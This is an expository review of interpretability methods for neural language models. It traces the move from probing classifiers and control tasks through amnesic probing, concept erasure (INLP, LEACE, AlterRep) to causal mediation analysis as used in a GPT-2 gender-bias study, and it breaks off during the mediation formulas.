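# From probing to activation patching: causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions in NLP

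## Background: what probes show and what they leave open

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a given output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its intermediate values with those from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) developed the technique around 2020 while studying gender bias, grammatical agreement and logical inference. Researchers studying the internal circuits of language models later adopted it.

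Before then, the usual tool was the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal values. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate. Their accuracy is harder to interpret, so several groups turned to experiments that change the internal values instead of only recording them.

### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

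A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which several early patching studies used, predicts each token from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole text. For the three tokens "the cat sat" the product is:

$$P(\text{the cat sat}) = P(\text{the}) \times P(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) \times P(\text{sat} \mid \text{the cat})$$

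GPT-2 is a transformer, a network design that dates from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the computation in full; an outline is enough here. The model first looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. A block computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there, so that at token position $i$ layer $l$ does two additions:

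$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads its input from the stream and writes its result back to it.

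An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. Only heads move information from one position to another. To give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the model needs at least one head that carries information about "keys" to a later position.

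The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the numbers that come out of the non-linear function. Others use the word more loosely. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history and survey of causal methods, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use it for any single entry of an activation vector. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. "Representation" usually means the same thing.

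After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

BERT, the other model common in this literature, has much the same parts as GPT-2 but a different training task. Jacob Devlin and colleagues explain in *BERT* (2018) that training hides some of the tokens in a text at random, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. GPT-2 predicts each token only from the words to its left. Experiments on GPT-2 therefore usually measure the probability of the next word, while those on BERT usually measure the probability of a hidden word or the output of a classifier on top of BERT.

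### Probing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the sixth layer of a model encodes parts of speech. The researcher freezes the model's weights and runs it on sentences in which linguists have labelled every word's part of speech, storing each word's sixth-layer activation vector with its label. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector alone. If the classifier does well on sentences it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the layer encodes part of speech.

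In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the original model as a function $f$ from a text $x$ to an output $y$, its activations at layer $l$ as $f_l(x)$, and the probe as a separate function $g$ from $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. Awkwardly, the definition of $g$ does not include the output $y$.

The earliest probing studies Belinkov identifies date from 2015 and examined fixed word vectors. Probing spread after BERT and GPT-2 appeared. According to Mueller and colleagues, this was because the new models clearly outperformed their predecessors, nobody knew why, and they were far too large to inspect neuron by neuron. A probe takes little effort to train on any layer of any model.

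Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and points out that this number means little without a baseline. One baseline is a classifier that always guesses the most common label. Another is a probe on a network with random weights, which is hard to beat because even random features of a sentence hold a good deal of information that a classifier can decode.

### The probe may learn the task itself

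A probe is itself trained, so with enough capacity and labelled examples it can memorise which words tend to be nouns, using the activations only to identify each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much a probe relies on such memorisation.

Hewitt and Liang's control task replaces the real labels with meaningless ones. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping the tags about as frequent as in the real data. Every occurrence of a word then has the same tag, whatever the context. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and they prefer probes with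 high selectivity.

They tested probes on ELMo, an older, recurrent language model from just before BERT. The simplest probe, a linear one, reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its gain over the linear probe was almost entirely on the random tags. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did, raising selectivity in part-of-speech tagging from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points.

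Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. In part-of-speech probing, ELMo's lower layer has higher accuracy than its upper layer (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the lower layer, so a probe there can rely on it more.

Their claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task is too strong, because the representation can also affect how well a probe learns random labels. The linear probe's score on random tags, which is its accuracy minus its selectivity, is 71.2% on the lower layer and 65.2% on the upper. The type of probe is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into a similar problem with a probe that works by prompting the model, which scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. This made it the least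 selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, argues that control tasks imitate language poorly, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in a control task. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), prefer to measure how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which reflects both the success of extraction and the effort it takes. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

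The idea behind control tasks has nonetheless lasted, with adjustments. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to distinguish between internal states that recover when patched and states that fail. A probe could take a shortcut by relying on a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. That may well be right, but no control task tests whether the network uses the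 property.

### The network may encode what it never uses

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) designed an experiment to address that question in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, they kept only the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so it cannot help a network choose between answers. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on a sample of equal size from the full collection, where tense does vary, and then probed both sets of networks for tense.

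One network, which reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal states, gave a probing accuracy of 82.93% after ordinary training and 82.79% after training on the past-tense pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Across four network designs and three properties (tense, subject number and object number), the largest gap between the two kinds of training was 2.6 points. Memorised words cannot account for the high scores, because the words that carried the probed property in the probe's test data did not occur in its training data.

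Part of the explanation is that all the networks started with word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text, which already held information about tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy for the averaging network dropped to 63.75% with ordinary training and 63.07% with past-tense training. This weakens the strongest reading of the first result, that inference training itself fills a network with useless grammar. The main point still holds, because accuracy was above chance and hardly depended on whether tense could be of any use.

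They also ran a version of the experiment on artificial, non-linguistic data. The inputs were pairs of strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The c did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it from the activations with accuracy well above chance. The effect was weaker in networks with smaller internal vectors, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

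None of these networks was a transformer, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to later work. Probes and behaviour do not disagree in every study. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that properties that were easier to extract, by Voita and Titov's measure, tended to be ones that the model's predictions followed. A successful probe can be a reasonable first guess about what a network uses, but it cannot confirm that guess.

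### A network with an idle value

The distinction between encoded and used information is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe one that takes three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes three internal activations from them. It is convenient to name these:

- pair-sum, which equals $i+j$
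- total, which equals $i+j+k$
- last, which equals $k$

The output is a weighted sum of the three activations, with weights 0, 1 and 0, so the network adds its inputs correctly. A probe on pair-sum will recover $i+j$ without error and needs no training, because the activation already equals $i+j$. But pair-sum has an output weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output.

A second network could have the same three activations but output weights of 1, 0 and 1. It also returns $i+j+k$ for every input, but it does so by adding pair-sum to last and does not use total. Because the two networks have identical activations and outputs on every possible input, no probe, however carefully controlled, could tell them apart, and neither could any test of their outputs.

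Replacing an activation separates them at once. Run either network on (1, 2, 3), and separately on (4, 5, 6), then repeat the run on (1, 2, 3) with one activation copied over from the run on (4, 5, 6):

| Run | Pair-sum | Total | Last | Output, weights 0, 1, 0 | Output, weights 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Input (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 15 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Input (1, 2, 3), pair-sum copied | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
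| Input (1, 2, 3), total copied | 3 | 15 | 3 | 15 | 6 |

Copying pair-sum leaves the first network's output at 6 but changes the second network's to 12, which is 4 + 5 + 3. Copying total changes the first network's output but not the second's.

One could read the weights of a network this small. In a real transformer, an activation in an early layer affects the output through many later heads and neurons, most of them non-linear, so reading the weights is seldom practical. The gap between encoding and use also appears in real transformers. In a BERT model that Geiger and colleagues trained on logical inference, probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they examined, and correcting for selectivity made no real difference. Interventions picked out only a few of those locations.

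### Interventions, and why networks make good subjects

An intervention sets an input or an activation to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Geiger and colleagues define it formally for a causal model, a set of variables with an equation that gives each variable's value in terms of the others. Setting a variable $X$ to $x$ means replacing the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and keeping every other equation unchanged.

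Setting $X$ to $x$ differs from selecting runs in which $X$ happened to equal $x$. In the network with output weights 0, 1 and 0, pair-sum and the output have a solid positive correlation across ordinary runs because both depend on $i$ and $j$. Intervening on pair-sum shows that it contributes nothing to the output.

In activation patching, the researcher edits one run, called the base run, by inserting a value from a run on another input, called the source run. In the table, (1, 2, 3) is the base input and (4, 5, 6) is the source input. In other interventions, as Mueller and colleagues note, the replacement value is an average over many inputs, or zero. The choice matters because an intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. The patch in the table already does this, since it leaves a pair-sum of 9 and a last of 3 next to a total of 6, when 9 and 3 make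 12. This does no harm in a network this simple, but the effect of an unnatural combination is much harder to predict in a large non-linear one.

A patient who takes drug A cannot also take drug B at the same moment, so nobody can observe what drug B would have done for that patient. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) call this problem by its statistical name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical trials get around it by comparing groups and estimating an average effect. With a network, a researcher can run the same sentence through the same weights under both conditions and subtract one result from the other. This shows the effect on each individual sentence directly, and averaging over sentences is optional. Geiger and colleagues make a related point when they call neural networks "completely closed and controlled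 systems", in which every internal value can be measured and changed.

Researchers still have to decide which of a model's many activations to change, and what to change them to. Vig and colleagues changed single neurons and attention heads to split the effect of an input into direct and indirect parts. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) stayed closer to probing in *Amnesic Probing*. They used probes to find a property in BERT's activations, erased it, and checked whether the model's word predictions got worse.

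## Interventions built from probes: amnesic probing

A linear probe's weights pick out directions in a network's activations along which a property varies, so a researcher can use a trained probe to edit activations as well as read them. The first such edits added information to a network, while amnesic probing removes it.

### Correcting a hidden state

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time. Each layer carries two vectors from word to word, a hidden state and a memory cell. The model had to give the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one when several words separated the verb from its subject.

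Their probes predicted from the LSTM's internal state whether the verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the LSTM later preferred the wrong form, the probes were already less accurate around the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore paused the LSTM just after the subject and measured the error $E$ between the probe's prediction and the correct number $z$. They moved the activations $a$ a small step in the direction that reduces this error, then let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence:

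$$a' = a - \eta\,\nabla_a E(\text{probe}(a), z), \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

One test sentence began "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the edit, the LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher score than "suggests" (−5.70 vs. −5.75, on a logarithmic scale). After the edit, "suggest" fell to −6.44 and "suggests" rose slightly to −5.69, while scores for the words in between hardly changed. Across the test set, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. There were only 41 natural sentences, so the gain there amounts to three sentences, compared with 18 of the 369 nonsense sentences.

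The edit requires the correct answer for each sentence, so it did not make the LSTM a better language model. The result is evidence that the LSTM's later steps depend on the directions the probe found. Giulianelli and colleagues compared edited runs with unedited ones, not with runs given random edits of the same size, but random edits would be unlikely to favour the correct verb. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits them with the first demonstration that a trained probe can steer a model's behaviour.

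### Iterative nullspace projection

To find out whether a network needs a property, a researcher has to remove it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a method for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Their main aim was fairness, for example keeping a person's gender out of a classifier's decisions. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
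2. Project every activation vector onto the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors that the classifier's weights map to zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, stopping when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

For a property with two values, the classifier has a single weight vector $w$. If $w$ has length one, the projection of a vector $x$ is:

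$$Px = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

If the classifier's weight vector is $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $x = (2, 1)$ has a score of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. The projection subtracts $2w = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a score of zero. The vector $(-0.4, -2.2)$ has a score of −2, so it lies on the other side of the classifier's boundary. Its projection is also $(0.8, -0.6)$, so the classifier gives both vectors the same score after projection.

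One round is seldom enough in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because other directions usually still predict the property to some extent. But each round also removes dimensions from the data. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would leave only the zero vector. A round can remove more dimensions when there are more labels. A classifier for 41 labels has 41 weight vectors, so one round can remove 41 directions.

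### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT-base, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. They erased a property from the last layer's activations, and the word-prediction layer then computed its output from what remained. In the main experiment, BERT's input was the whole text, including the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If that hurts word prediction as much as the erasure does, there is no evidence that BERT uses the property. The second control restores the property by appending a vector for the correct label to the erased activations and retraining the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the label is enough to make up for the damage. They call this second control a test of selectivity, but it is unrelated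 to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure for probes.

The table gives their results in per cent, apart from the number of directions. The last three columns are word-prediction accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | After erasure | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's grammatical relation) | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
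| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity (such as a person or place) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Accuracy in the last column can exceed 94% because the control involves extra training. Retraining with labels but without erasure also improved accuracy by three to four points.

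Phrase starts are the clearest case of information that a probe can detect but the word-prediction layer does not depend on. The probe's accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label. Erasing the property left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. Erasing fine-grained part of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, far below the 56.5% that remained after random removal.

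In a second set of experiments, Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Most of the damage was to grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences they inspected, the model's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say". This pattern fits a loss of part-of-speech information better than it fits general damage.

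### How well the controls support the results

The dependency result is much weaker. Erasure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions already lowered accuracy to 12.3%. Erasing the dependency information lowered it only about five points further. When the words were hidden, accuracy was 4.67% in both conditions, which by Elazar and colleagues' own rule is not evidence that the model uses dependency information. Restoring the label brought accuracy back to only 20.5%.

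The number of directions INLP removes overstates the number of dimensions lost. For dependency labels with hidden words, INLP removed 820 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in the space, so some directions must overlap. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the visible-word experiment and measured the loss directly. When INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels, the number of independent dimensions in their test data fell from 739 to 110, a loss after which hardly any network could work normally.

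Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also failed to reproduce the result for fine part of speech. INLP needed 765 directions this time, and word prediction was better after erasure (14.6%) than after random removal (4.9%). They attribute the difference to chance factors in training the classifiers, such as the starting weights. They did reproduce the coarse part-of-speech result, with word prediction worse after erasure (73.0%) than after random removal (90.2%).

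Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance, with a rank correlation of 0.085 across the six properties. Six properties are too few to settle this, since a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Their measure of importance, the drop in accuracy after a property is removed, is also questionable because it ranks the properties in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed for each. Subtracting the drop caused by removing random directions moves dependency labels from first place to fourth and raises the rank correlation to about 0.58.

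*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also supports the general point. It finds that the accuracy of syntax probes does not convincingly predict models' performance on tests of syntax.

The phrase-start result also needs qualifying, because it concerns only BERT's last layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased phrase starts from earlier layers, with the word hidden, the largest losses, though small, came at layers 5 and 7. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and no longer use them by the last.

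### Correlated properties and leftover traces

A classifier trained to predict one property may also rely on others that tend to occur with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. They consider a classifier trained to maximize the margin between two classes. Such a classifier gives some weight to another feature if it helps to separate the examples nearest the boundary, because doing so widens the margin.

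In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose the first coordinate encodes a person's profession and the second their gender. An ideal eraser would set the second coordinate to zero and leave the first alone. But a gender probe with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ uses both coordinates, and projecting out its weight direction turns $(-0.4, -2.2)$ into $(0.8, -0.6)$. This flips the sign of the profession coordinate and removes only part of the gender coordinate.

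Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to rely on the property being erased. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody", which are common in contradictions. Erasing negation should not have affected this classifier, but whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, repeated projection eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

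Removing random directions does not guard against this error, because random directions are not especially likely to align with correlated features. Restoring the label is a better check, but it is imperfect because a label that correlates with a lost feature also restores some of that feature.

Erasure can also remove too little, because INLP only removes information that a linear classifier can use. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time. This matters less in BERT's last layer, where little non-linear computation remains, than in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers largely rebuilt it, and probes on those layers lost only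 5.7 to 12.7 points.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that also makes a property harder for non-linear classifiers to recover. The method erases the property more thoroughly when it keeps fewer dimensions, so thorough erasure again risks losing other information.

An erasure that changes nothing is also hard to interpret because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, a network may hold redundant copies of the information or reach the same answer by another route. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports a case in which removing the few directions that INLP had found was uninformative. Its remedy is "mnestic probing", which keeps only those directions and discards the rest.

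### Erasing with fewer directions

Much of the collateral damage comes from INLP's many rounds, which later methods avoid. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced least-squares concept erasure in *LEACE* (2023). They prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation vector. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class mean, so classes with equal means get equal average scores. Under the usual convex loss functions, variation around that average cannot reduce the loss.

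An eraser therefore only has to make the class means coincide. LEACE does so in a single step, with no classifier to train:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\,W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts that part from $x$. This edit changes the activations less, in average squared distance, than any other linear edit that equalises the class means.

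For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still did not fully remove the property. When amnesic probing was rerun with LEACE on unmasked words, the removal had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found layer 11 the most important for coarse part of speech, after controlling for the effect of removing random directions.

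Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP with LEACE and with Mean Projection. Mean Projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), is a simpler method that finds its directions from differences between class means. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with accuracy after random removal in parentheses. BERT scored 94.1% before any edit.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
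|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean Projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With the newer methods, erasing any of the three properties lowers accuracy more than random removal does, and restoring the label brings accuracy back to over 96%. The original conclusion that these properties matter therefore still holds, but the effects are far smaller. Erasing fine-grained part of speech lowers accuracy by 23 points with LEACE, compared with about 80 with INLP.

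Random removal also matches only the number of directions removed, not the size of the change. For fine part of speech, the cosine similarity between activations before and after the edit was 0.80 for Mean Projection and 0.96 for its random control, where 1 means no change in direction. Some of the extra damage could come from the larger edit.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares erasure with random edits matched in energy, a measure of the size of the change. It applies LEACE to BERT-base and tests several abilities. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on an inference task from 59% to 45.7%, but averaged over the deeper layers, erasing it slightly improved performance. Results from a single layer can therefore be misleading about how much a network depends on a property.

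Because LEACE does so little damage, researchers can apply it to every layer at once. *LEACE* reports that erasing part of speech this way in LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser, spectral attribute removal, raised the error to 3.24. The result depends so much on the eraser that neither figure can measure how much LLaMA relies on part of speech.

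LEACE's guarantee applies to linear classifiers on data like that used to fit it. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) tests an eraser meant to remove information about a sentence's language. A linear classifier could still identify languages outside the fitting data almost every time. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) treats successful erasure as a loss of linear readability, not as proof that the information is gone.

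### Setting a property to its opposite value

Instead of deleting a property, a researcher can reverse it. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, built such a method, AlterRep, on top of INLP. It splits an activation $h$ into a part $h^N$ in the nullspace and a part along the classifiers' directions $w$. It leaves the first part alone and gives the second whichever sign the researcher wants:

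$$h^{\pm} = h^N \pm \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the vector $(2, 1)$ becomes $(-0.4, -2.2)$, its mirror image across the classifier's boundary.

Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep on sentences such as "The skater the officers love [hidden verb] happy." The verb belongs to the main clause and should agree with "skater". If BERT represented it as part of the relative clause "the officers love", BERT would be expected to make it agree with "officers" instead. The researchers could therefore predict the kind of error as well as its size. To keep the edit from changing grammatical number directly, they trained the classifiers only on sentences with past-tense verbs, whose form does not depend on number.

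Shifting the masked verb's representation "inside" the relative clause at layer 7 of BERT-base raised the probability of the wrong verb form by 14 percentage points. Shifting it further "outside" at layer 6 lowered that probability by 2 points, from a baseline of only 8%. In sentences where BERT's original prediction was wrong, the reduction reached 16 points. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern, and the edit had no significant effect where both nouns had the same number. Only edits to the middle layers worked as predicted, although probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer.

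General damage explains these results less well than it explains a drop in accuracy, because one edit increased errors and the opposite edit reduced them. Correlated features may still confound the results, since the directions come from probes. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about negative results, because later non-linear layers may transform an edit in ways that a linear method cannot capture.

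Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared erasure and reversal directly. They trained separate probes to measure how fully an edit changed the intended property and how far it left another property alone, then combined the two measurements into a reliability score between 0 and 1. In BERT's last layer, using the same classifiers for both methods, AlterRep scored 0.83 and INLP 0.46. In layers 1 to 9, methods that follow a non-linear probe's gradient did better than AlterRep. Giulianelli and colleagues had also followed a probe's gradient in 2018.

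INLP's low score may be partly due to the test. If a property is fully erased, the probe used to check the erasure should assign equal probability to singular and plural, but that probe was trained only on activations from ordinary sentences. Canby and colleagues attribute the problem to erasure itself. Changing "boy" to plural corresponds to a real sentence with "boys" in it, whereas no English noun corresponds to "boy" with its number removed.

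Reversal can produce unnatural activations too. Ravfogel and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4, which would move $(2, 1)$ to $(-4, -7)$ in the two-dimensional example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. In other cases, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains, the edit can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Researchers can instead copy the value from a source run, as Vig and colleagues did in their study of gender bias.

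## Causal mediation analysis and the gender-bias study

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, gives a precise meaning to the change in a model's output when a researcher copies a neuron's value from one run into another. It divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, and the part that does not. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators and looked for the ones that carry gender information from a word like "nurse" to the pronoun GPT-2 predicts later.

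### Mediation in medicine

De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Mediation analysis with intermediate confounding*, distinguish a long tradition in the social sciences from a more recent one in epidemiology. Social scientists mostly used linear models, in which every arrow between two variables has a fixed coefficient. The direct effect is the coefficient on the arrow from cause to outcome, the effect along a longer path is the product of its coefficients, and the effects along all the paths add up to the total effect. These rules fail when the size of one effect depends on the value of another variable, as it often does in medicine.

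Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, defined these effects without assuming linearity. A history of Robins's work, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), explains the definitions with a trial of a programme to stop smoking. Suppose everyone in the programme quits and nobody in the control group does. Doctors test for high blood pressure after one year and count heart attacks after two, and quitting reduces both. To find how much of the protection against heart attacks does not come from lower blood pressure, one would compare a person who keeps smoking with the same person after quitting, but with the blood pressure they would have had as a smoker. Robins and Greenland called the difference the pure direct effect.

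No ordinary trial shows that second case, because anyone who quits also has the blood pressure that follows from quitting. Even a crossover trial, in which each participant spends time both with and without the exposure, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, took up the problem in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). As *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) notes, Pearl relabelled the pure effects "natural". One of Pearl's examples is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Let $x$ stand for taking the drug and $x^*$ for not taking it. $Y_x$ is the patient's outcome with the drug, and $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin the patient would take with the drug. The three effects for one patient are:

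$$\text{TE} = Y_x - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{NDE} = Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$$

- The total effect (TE) compares taking the drug with not taking it, while the patient uses aspirin as they normally would.
- The natural direct effect (NDE) gives the patient the drug but keeps aspirin at the amount they would take without it. This tells the manufacturer how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches.
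- The natural indirect effect (NIE) withholds the drug but gives the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

Averaging over patients gives the effects for a population. The controlled direct effect is measured with aspirin fixed at the same chosen dose for everyone. It has no indirect counterpart, because no fixed dose of aspirin can remove the drug's direct effect. This matters for neural networks, where researchers usually want to measure the effect that passes through a component. According to Vig and colleagues, Zhao and Hastie had already applied mediation analysis to simpler machine-learning models in 2019, but considered only total and controlled direct effects.

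### When the parts do not add up

The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, and recovery is scored as 1 and no recovery as 0, the total effect is 1, all of it from the interaction between the drug and aspirin. The direct effect is 0 because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the indirect effect is 0 because aspirin does nothing without the drug.

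In general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change:

$$\text{TE}(x^* \to x) = \text{NIE}(x^* \to x) - \text{NDE}(x \to x^*)$$

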